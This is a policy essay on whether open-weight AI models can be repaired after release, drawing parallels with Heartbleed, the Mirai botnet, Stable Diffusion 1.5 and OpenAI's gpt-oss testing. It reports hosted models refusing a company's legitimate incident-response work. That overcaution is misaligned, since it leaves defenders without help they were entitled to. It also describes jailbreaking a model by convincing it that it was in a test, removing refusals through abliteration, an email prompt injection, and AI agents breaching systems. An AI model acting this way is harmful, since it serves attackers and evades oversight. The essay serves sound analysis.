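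Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells access to them, did not sign. In a reply published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, that a ban would do nothing about criminals, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, promote competition and give customers more control. He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and gave biology as an example, where he thinks a defence could take years longer to prepare than an attack. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

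Anthropic profits from hosted models, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused it of using safety to protect its business. The letter's signatories have commercial reasons too. Neither side offers measurements of whether openness has made models safer. The letter relies mainly on the example of software, so its argument depends on how much of that example applies to weights.

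### What inspection finds in a model

Anyone who knew the programming language and looked in the right place could see that OpenSSL's code lacked a check. They could also read the repaired lines and confirm that a false length would no longer cause a leak. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, told Wired that open source works well for operating systems but that people cannot scrutinise AI models in the same way.

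Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison when a user presents the question as a scene in a play. Outsiders who have the weights can discover this by trying thousands of questions, but the fault doesn't lie in any single one of the model's billions of weights. The developer would typically train the model further on similar requests paired with refusals, which changes many weights slightly. The model may still answer the same question in a poem or in another language, and it may start refusing harmless questions about chemistry. Testers can report how often the new version gives a dangerous answer, but they can't confirm by reading the weights that it never will.

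Outside testers do find such weaknesses. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an earlier model from Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. A researcher had altered the model's standing instructions and persuaded it that it was running in a test environment. Mindgard told Moonshot, but had received no answer when CBS News published the article. Mindgard could only describe what it had seen, whereas an outsider who found a flaw in OpenSSL could have proposed the exact lines of code to correct it.

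Having the weights does allow research that nobody can do through a website. Scientists can record what happens inside a model as it answers and use what they learn to improve the next model, whether open or hosted. The same access helps people who want to remove safeguards. In a technique called abliteration, they compare a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find a pattern that goes with refusing, and edit the weights directly to suppress it, much as a programmer changes a line of code. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated".

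### Owners who want the repair, and holders who don't

The people running vulnerable servers after Heartbleed were its potential victims, so a letter from university researchers could get them to act. Someone who has removed a model's refusals in order to plan a fraud wants the safeguards gone, so a similar letter would give him no reason to restore them.

Replacing the keys was a partial exception even among server owners. The owner had to do the work, but the passwords and messages at risk belonged largely to visitors. Nine in ten of the slower sites did not replace their keys for at least a month.

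The owner of a leaked key can also limit the damage better than the developer of a leaked or published model can. Once a site has created a new key and browsers reject the old certificate, a thief can no longer use the stolen key to impersonate the site, although he may still be able to read old traffic he recorded. A criminal who finds an older model good enough can keep using his copy, whatever the developer releases afterwards.

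### Flaws that new versions do repair

Part of the open-source record does apply to open-weight models, because a model needs ordinary software around it. The programs that load the weights, pass questions to the model and prepare training data consist of code that people can read and patch. In 2024 the security company Wiz found that attackers could take over some computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using open-weight models at home or in an office. Ollama's developers released a corrected version within days. Older weight files could also contain instructions that a computer would carry out when it opened them, so a criminal could hide a virus in a model. Hugging Face promoted a safer file format that stores only the numbers, and many developers adopted it.

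In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing code. The company closed both, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Because the code ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the repair took effect as soon as the company made it. Owners who run such programs themselves have to install the updates, and some will be late, as they were with Heartbleed. But most have a reason to act, because the flaw endangers them.

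Some weaknesses in the weights themselves also hurt the holder. Suppose an accountant uses an open-weight model to sort her email, and a thief sends her a message with an instruction in small print to forward him her latest bank statements. The model may follow the instruction, since it receives her request and the thief's text together and does not reliably tell them apart. Developers can train a later version to resist such tricks more often. The accountant will want that version, so she downloads the new weights, points her program to them and deletes the old file.

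This repair has limits that OpenSSL's did not. Training makes the attack less likely to work but does not rule it out, so she should still prevent the model from sending mail without her approval. If she fine-tuned the old model on her own records, she must fine-tune the new one too and check that it still sorts her mail correctly. She also has to hear about the new version, because few programs for running models update the weights automatically. Still, she and the developer want the same thing, and most holders who use a model for ordinary work are in her position. For them, releasing an open-weight model and improving it later can work much as it does for other software.

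### Hugging Face's investigation

The strongest recent support for the signatories' claim about defenders comes from the same break-in at Hugging Face. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and they wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had touched and which actions were decoys.

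Hugging Face began with leading hosted models. To analyse the attack, it had to submit the attackers' real commands and code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later report, quoted in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. By its account, the analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

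Hugging Face distributes open weights, so it has an interest in telling this story, but others have had similar trouble. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a team there asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and using the other would have meant accepting a less capable model. These two cases do not establish how often defenders meet this obstacle or how often attackers benefit from not facing it.

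Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had driven the attack. Fortune reports that OpenAI later said a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. The attack therefore came from closed models, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped to investigate it. This supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe, but it does not show whether anyone could repair GLM-5.2 if it proved dangerous. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no outside provider could block the company's requests, and a criminal would value it for the same reason.

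Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it passed its complaint on to the providers. The providers can correct excessive refusals for all their customers at once, or give wider access to security teams they have vetted. Hugging Face advised other companies to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they could run themselves, so that they would not have to wait for a provider to change its rules during one.

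## Mirai and the devices nobody could update

In the 2010s, makers sold millions of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers with weak security and no practical way to receive a fix. These devices, part of what is called the Internet of Things (IoT), are the closest parallel in ordinary software to published model weights, because the maker's mistakes usually lasted as long as the product stayed in use. In August 2016, malware called Mirai began taking over these devices, and within weeks its operators were using them to knock large websites offline.

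### How Mirai spread

Makers often gave every unit of a product the same factory password. One brand of camera used 123456, and one internet telephone used 54321. Many devices also accepted connections from anywhere on the internet through Telnet, an old way of controlling a computer by typing commands on another one. Owners rarely changed the passwords. On some models they couldn't, because the Telnet password was built into the software and stayed the same when the owner set a new one on the settings page.

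*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how Mirai spread, based on its code. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until another device answered on Telnet. It then tried ten logins, picked at random from a list of 62. When one worked, it sent the address and password to the attacker's server. A second program logged in, identified the device's processor type and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy shut down rival malware and began looking for more devices while it waited for commands.

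Mirai stayed only in a camera's working memory, so restarting the camera removed it. But the camera still had its factory password, so another infected device could log in and infect it again.

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one person's control. Mirai's operators used theirs for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it cannot serve its real users.

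Antonakakis and colleagues measured the botnet by watching 4.7 million unused internet addresses for seven months. They identified Mirai's messages by a number that is normally random but that Mirai set equal to the destination address. The first infections appeared on 1 August 2016. Mirai had about 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The botnet doubled in size every 75 minutes at first, about half as fast as Code Red. It stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November.

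Most of the devices the researchers could identify were cameras, video recorders and routers, some from large makers such as Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco. But the researchers could identify the device behind fewer than a third of the responses they collected, partly because Mirai disabled the services that normally reveal a device's model.

### The attacks on Krebs, Dyn and Lonestar

On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. It was the largest of 269 attacks on his site in four years. Akamai, which protected the site, withdrew its support, and Krebs had to move to a Google service, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* by Bursztein, one of the researchers.

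Between late September and the end of February, the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. The attack with the widest effects, on 21 October, targeted Dyn, a company that runs part of the domain name system (DNS), which turns web addresses into the numbers of the machines that host them. The machines at Amazon, Netflix, Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and GitHub were working, but many people could not reach them because their browsers could not look up the numbers.

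About 71% of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched machines that Antonakakis and colleagues had seen spreading Mirai, so other machines may have taken part. The attacker also sent traffic to PlayStation and Xbox servers, and the researchers concluded that he was probably after gaming companies and that the damage to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

Some attackers worked for pay. Lonestar Cell, a telecommunications company in Liberia, suffered 616 attacks, more than any other target. Bursztein reports that Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, later confessed to taking $10,000 from another Liberian provider to attack its competitors.

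### Why owners and makers did nothing

A maker could easily have written a fix for a shared password. Most of the trouble came from the second and third conditions for repair, which are getting the fix to the devices and having their owners accept it.

Many of the devices had no automatic updating, and few had a screen that could display a warning. To update one, an owner would have had to find the maker's website, download the file for that exact model and install it by hand. Antonakakis and colleagues explain that researchers had written to server operators after Heartbleed, but that nobody could easily write to the owners of these devices, because nothing public identifies the owner of a camera on a home connection. Makers had also stopped supporting some models that people were still using.

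Finding the maker could also be hard. After the attack on Dyn, the Chinese company Xiongmai offered to recall some of the products it had sold in the United States. Its circuit boards were inside cameras and recorders that other companies sold under their own names, so an owner might never have heard of Xiongmai.

Most owners had no reason to suspect an infection, because an infected camera still worked. Most infected devices used little bandwidth when searching for others, and an attack might last less than a minute. The attacks mostly hurt people elsewhere. When Mirai attacked Krebs, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of all Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States. A shopkeeper in Bogotá who replaced her camera would have paid for it herself, but most of the people who benefited would have been strangers.

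Owners who do not bear the harm have little reason to install a fix. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the makers had little reason to prevent it either. A maker earned money when it sold a camera but would have earned nothing from years of security updates. Customers could not see which of two cameras was more secure, so they tended to buy the cheaper one.

Deutsche Telekom's routers had an update channel, and their owners noticed the attack. In late November 2016 Kaye released a version of Mirai that entered routers through the system providers use to manage them remotely. He wanted to control the routers secretly, but a bug knocked about 900,000 of the company's routers offline. The company quickly sent out a patch that needed little action from customers. Antonakakis and colleagues found that European networks that had suddenly become some of the most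 infected had dropped back by 10 December. They also note that the attack had come in through the update mechanism.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of shifting the burden to device owners, using Mirai infections at a Dutch internet provider. The provider blocked some infected customers from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, and 92% of those infections disappeared within 14 days. Customers who received only an email were no more likely to get rid of the infection than customers who received no warning. More than half of the infections disappeared even without a warning, perhaps because restarting a device clears Mirai.

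### The code that nobody could withdraw

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the attack on Krebs, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai. Others quickly used it to set up their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they could not be sure that each had a different operator. The attack on Dyn, three weeks after the release, used a different group of control servers from the attack on Krebs. From November to February, the researchers collected 48 new password lists as operators adapted the code to other devices.

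*Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, a later study that used 7,500 decoy devices, likewise attributes much of the spread of IoT botnets to the published code. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and two others pleaded guilty in a US court to charges that included running Mirai. Anyone can still download copies of the code despite their convictions.

One descendant, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024 and, according to Krebs on Security (2025), is built on the 2016 code. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, put its size at about 500,000 devices in autumn 2025 (*Aisuru botnet*). That October its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind home routers, which older versions could not contact directly. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) reports that the two had taken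 over more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions. Their attack in November 2025 lasted 35 seconds and peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives estimates of their combined size ranging from one to four million devices.

In January 2026 the security company Synthient revealed how the Kimwolf botnet was getting into home networks. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method, Krebs on Security (2026) reports. New botnets built on Mirai were still appearing in August, including one that relays traffic through other people's devices, which Poireault (2026) described in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for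 more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that attackers were still trying a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

### Cleaning up from outside

Authorities sometimes intervened because owners would not act. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that hackers working for the Chinese state had taken over. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported. The FBI also changed the routers' settings to keep the hackers out, but restarting a router undid the change.

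In September 2024 the FBI took over the control servers of another China-linked botnet, which ran a version of Mirai on more than 200,000 devices worldwide, and used them to send the malware a command to disable itself. The owners did not have to do anything, and many probably never knew. The operation removed the malware but could not repair the weaknesses that had let it in.

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains and servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). An infected television can't receive commands without those servers, but it is still vulnerable to the next botnet.

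In 2017 someone tried a cruder remedy by releasing BrickerBot without device owners' permission. It logged into insecure devices much as Mirai did, then corrupted their storage so that they stopped working. This gave owners a reason to replace the devices, but they had to pay for a decision they hadn't made, and the replacements could have the same flaw.

### Making the manufacturer responsible

Laws can instead make manufacturers responsible for security, since they are far fewer than owners and easier to find. The UK's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024 and covers most consumer products that connect to the internet or a network. It bans shared factory passwords, so each device must have its own or make the owner choose one. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report security problems and say how long they will supply security updates. Those that break the rules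 can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The password rule would have stopped the original Mirai, but the law sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software from baby monitors to routers, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guides firms on cyber-resilience law* (2026) explains. Makers must fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must generally provide security updates for free. Updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the owner opts out.

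The act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty also covers products already on the market. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Until then makers can sell cameras in the EU that don't meet its update requirements, and most cameras bought before then will never have to meet them.

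A required update channel is only as safe as the company that runs it. On 20 November 2026 the router maker GL.iNet discovered that intruders had used its cloud service to install malware on customers' devices. It closed that route the same day, but the malware stayed, and owners still had to install new software themselves, according to Cybernews' *Hackers infect GL.iNet routers and KVMs with malware*. In another case the maker appears to have been the attacker, so owners could hardly rely on it for a fix. Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* attributes the malware, with high confidence, to Videostrong, the company that made the boxes.

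### Cameras and copied weights

The owner of an insecure camera and the holder of an open-weight model can both leave other people to suffer the harm. But the camera owner is only careless and does not want to keep Mirai, so investigators could remove it without his help. A fraudster who has stripped a model's safeguards would resist a similar intervention and could store spare copies.

Devices also wear out or get left behind when their owners move, so the number of insecure devices falls if new ones are more secure. The UK and EU laws can work through this replacement, although the Linksys flaw suggests it may take more than a decade. Model weights don't wear out, because their holder can copy the file to a new computer and the copy works as well as the original.

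A hijacked camera is useful to an attacker only while it is connected, because it has to receive orders and send traffic. Researchers can therefore count infected devices, internet providers can block them, and police can seize the servers that control them. An open-weight model can run on a computer with no connection. A fraudster needs the internet to send his messages, but he can write them offline, and the messages do not reveal which model he used. Developers can count downloads, but they cannot see how many copies exist or what people do with them.

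Companies that run open-weight models for customers over the internet are a partial exception. Authorities can find such a company and order it to stop, as they can with an internet provider, though the order would not affect someone running the same model at home.

Model weights are less dangerous than insecure cameras in one way, because a model on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it, while attackers can use a camera without its owner doing anything. Most people with a copy of a model will never use it to hurt anyone, so defenders have far fewer people to worry about than there are copies. But defenders can't identify the dangerous ones by scanning the internet.

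The EU can require a camera maker to build a device that downloads fixes automatically, but a similar duty would do little for open model weights, because the developer cannot update copies that others have downloaded. Powers to recall a model have the same limitation.

Mirai's source code resembles published weights more closely than the cameras do. Its author gave it away, others adapted it, and a decade later criminals were using its descendants in far larger attacks. Defenders never got the code back, but they have limited the damage by targeting the insecure devices and control servers that a botnet needs. Those measures don't work against someone misusing a model at home, who needs neither.

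## Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image model that could not be withdrawn

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an AI model that generates images, could not be taken back after its release, much like Mirai's code. Runway, a New York company, released it in October 2022. Five weeks later Stability AI, the other company behind it, published a safer successor. Researchers then asked websites to stop distributing the old version, and in August 2024 Runway deleted it from Hugging Face. This is probably the closest anyone has come to recalling an open-weight model, but people can still download copies from Hugging Face in 2026.

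### A filter beside the model

An image model turns a written description into a picture. During training, a program adds random specks to a picture, and the model learns to identify the added specks, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts with only random specks and removes some at each step until the result fits the user's description. It can also combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse.

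From April 2022 OpenAI ran DALL-E 2, one of the first convincing image models, on its own computers. The company removed explicit pictures from the training data, filtered requests and finished pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of the model. But Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals.

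Stability AI, a London company, published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 22 August 2022. The company had paid for the computing, while researchers in Munich and at Runway did much of the design. The model ran on a graphics card that many gamers already owned. Its licence forbade harmful uses, and a filter blacked out finished pictures it classed as explicit. Anyone running the model at home could leave the filter out, which Kamachee and colleagues call trivial. They also found no public report that Stability had tested whether people could use the model to make sexual images of real people. Within weeks, other developers released tools that could train the model to reproduce a person's face from a handful of photographs, so abusers could also target people who weren't celebrities.

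Runway published version 1.5 on 20 October, while Stability was still delaying its own release to consider how to prevent illegal uses. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request and Hugging Face closed the matter. Even if the request had succeeded, some people would already have downloaded the model.

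### The successor that many users rejected

Stability's version 2.0, released on 24 November 2022, had a safeguard that nobody could switch off, because the company had removed explicit pictures from the data before training. A classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be explicit, and the company dropped everything above 0.1. The model therefore had few pictures from which to learn what naked bodies look like. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, chose to remove the pornography. He told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and pornography, because people could combine the two.

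Many users complained about the new model. The filter was so strict that it had also removed many harmless pictures of people from the training data, and the model drew bodies badly. Stability had also replaced the component that interprets the user's words, so requests for a particular artist's style worked less well. Add-ons made for version 1.5 were incompatible with the new model. Most of these complaints had nothing to do with abuse, but they gave ordinary users a reason to keep using version 1.5. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1, for which it had relaxed the filter.

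Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained popular after newer versions came out. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, called it the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery" (quoted in ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). He attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more heavily filtered versions.

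Download figures support him only in part, because they seldom separate users by version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to imitate real people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 variants examined closely, 96% targeted women. The total includes variants built on Flux, a newer model from another company, so it does not show how much of this activity depended on 1.5.

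Many users did move to SDXL, which Stability released in July 2023, because it made better images. Someone who wanted the old model for abuse had nothing to gain by switching to version 2.0, and the harm from that abuse fell on other people, as it did with the insecure cameras.

### Finding abuse images in the training data

Stability and Runway had both relied on LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. The non-profit organisation LAION had compiled it with funding from Stability. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked whether any of the links led to real photographs of child sexual abuse. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in many countries.

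The researchers therefore searched without looking at the pictures. They used several methods:

1. *Fingerprints that tolerate changes.* Microsoft's PhotoDNA service computes a fingerprint from a picture's appearance and compares it with those of known abuse images. It can recognise a picture that someone has resized.
2. *Fingerprints of exact files.* These match only identical copies of a file.
3. *Searches for similar pictures.* The team took 27 confirmed matches and looked up the entries in the list that most resembled them. This gave 2,773 candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, representing 43 different images, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
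4. *Classifiers.* Software picked out likely abuse images that were not yet in any database, and outside organisations checked them.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

These are tiny numbers in a list of five billion, and Thiel did not claim that they explained what the model could do. Stable Diffusion could already produce abuse images by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex. He thought the real photographs probably had some further influence, especially where the same picture appeared several times, since repetition could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Deleting only the abuse photographs would have left most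 of the problem. Version 2.0 dealt with more of it because Stability had removed explicit pictures in general.

The study recommended that people holding training sets derived from LAION-5B delete or clean them. For models based on version 1.5 without added safety measures, it recommended that distribution be "ceased where feasible", as Courthouse News reported. Thiel was asking hosts to make the model hard to find, saying that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download" (Fortune (2023)).

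### A cleaned dataset and a deleted model

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn its maker first. The complaint is reasonable for the dataset, which LAION could have removed sooner. An early warning would have made less difference to the model, which people had been downloading for over a year.

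On 30 August 2024 LAION issued a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared its list of links with more than 16 million fingerprints, most of them from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed. It deleted 2,236 matching links. LAION calls this an upper bound on known material, because many of the links no longer worked, and it disputes claims that the original contained many thousands of abuse images. Its method could find only images on the fingerprint lists.

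LAION also gave people with old copies a way to repair them. They could compare their copy with the new list and delete any entries that were not on it. The comparison did not reveal which links led to abuse, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of entries that were only doubtful. The process worked much like a software patch, and most laboratories had good reason to apply it, since they would not want to be caught with illegal images.

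Cleaning the dataset did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had finished training two years earlier. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, eight months after the Stanford study. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer maintained, and did not mention abuse. According to ABC News, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days before the deletion why the model was still available.

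The old link now led to an error. One user who followed it, aki0327, asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to the model, and another user replied with the address of a copy that volunteers had put on the site within about ten days of the deletion. In November 2025 the copy's page showed 2.36 million downloads. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the previous month, and programs that fetch the file repeatedly inflate the figure, so the number of people involved was far smaller. Still, demand for the three-year-old model was clearly considerable.

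Other copies were still on the site in the summer of 2026. In Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the uploader labels one copy as a mirror of Runway's deprecated page. In Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another uploader describes his copy as archival and points out that the model is several generations old. Most people who download these copies probably want to reproduce earlier work or keep old add-ons running.

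Hugging Face could also have removed the copies. Stanford addressed its recommendation to hosts, but only the original publisher acted on it, and only for its own page. The case shows that a publisher alone cannot withdraw a popular model. We still don't know how much harder the model would be to find if all the main hosts refused to carry it.

### What offenders use

In the first half of 2026, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), who are allowed to view abuse imagery, assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. That was 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Videos had risen much faster the year before, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

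These counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, as the charity acknowledges. They also cover images from both open and hosted generators, so they don't show how many came from version 1.5. The evidence about open models comes from offenders' discussions on dark web forums, where the analysts found that open models "remain the tool of choice" for making this material. Offenders can run them on their own machines, where no request is refused or reported. Some forums ban members who use hosted generators, because the companies could trace a request to a person.

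Offenders also train small add-on files that make an open model imitate a particular child or act. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified victims. The files are easy to share privately, so any total is probably too low.

Repair also comes too late for the victims. The charity's analysts know of a woman in her twenties, whom they call Olivia, whose abuser photographed her when she was between three and eight. Offenders have trained add-ons on those photographs and shared the add-ons for free, so they can make new images of abuse that never took place, and she cannot get these images back.

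Version 2.0 met the first condition for repair, since a fix existed and anyone could download it for free, but it failed the third because the people willing to accept it were not the ones causing harm.

### What removal still achieved

Deleting the original page had some effect. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working, and their developers had to choose a replacement. Companies that saw the word "deprecated" had a reason to move to something newer. Some casual users may have given up when they saw an error message, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

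This matters because many of the people who cause harm are not determined. In Spain in 2023, the authorities linked 11 boys to fake nude images of 20 girls aged between 11 and 17. The boys had used a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Kamachee and colleagues trace the dozens of such apps to the open models and tools that followed Stable Diffusion. The apps' customers need a working website, which a court can close. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of these sites. Most schoolboys do not run a model at home, which the lawsuit could not have prevented.

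Pressure on hosts has had similar results. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than the almost 35,000 that researchers had counted, most of them on Civitai, but the counts cover different periods and other copies may have gone elsewhere. Another website now archives material from Civitai to evade Civitai's moderation.

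Britain has since made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police can now act when they find a custom model on a suspect's computer, and hosts have a strong reason to delete one. The law does not cover ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people also use for landscapes and book covers. In March 2026 the IWF noted that no US federal law expressly banned abuse-image generators and that the EU was still negotiating its own rules.

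Version 1.5 will matter less as better models replace it, but some of its replacements have the same weaknesses. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten families of open-weight video models in October 2025 and found that a few accounted for most of the explicit material on the sites they studied. One family was the basis for 62% of the explicit variants on Civitai and its archive. The researchers argue that developers contribute to harm they could have foreseen and reduced when they train such models without filtering out explicit material, add too few safeguards and then publish the weights. They don't expect any safeguard to stop every offender, but they think extra effort and delay would deter many. Developers can add safeguards most easily before release, and some makers of language models have also tried filtering their training data.

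## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance, two attempts to make a model safe before release

A developer who cannot repair an open-weight model after publishing it has to do the safety work first. Two teams published detailed accounts of such work in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI trained the company's model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it, to help the company decide whether to publish gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second team removed dangerous biology from the training data so that their model would never learn it. Most of that team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

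### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single high-end processor.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues saw a flaw in this, because a determined attacker would change the model before using it. They therefore modified gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker would, and called this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, expert data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one a good deal further.

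OpenAI first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that this did not harm the model's general abilities. It then trained separate copies to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful answers to make the model more likely to give similar ones. The biology copy practised with a web browser and material from experts. The hacking copy practised on 264 competition puzzles, in which players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used the training system behind its own leading models, a system few attackers could have matched, and did not release the copies.

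OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed its hosted model o3 below that level, but had treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High when it released it in July 2025.

### The scores in biology and hacking

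OpenAI ran four of its own biology tests and compared the scores with those of human experts. In the table, a "strong" expert is one who outscored about four in five of the experts tested.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Describe the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions about things specialists rarely write down | 63% (strong expert) | Above |
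| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in published laboratory instructions | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in unpublished laboratory instructions | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

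During the tests, two more strong open-weight models came out in China, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. OpenAI then found that on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned these other models, so their worst cases were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested, which makes the danger gpt-oss added look even smaller.

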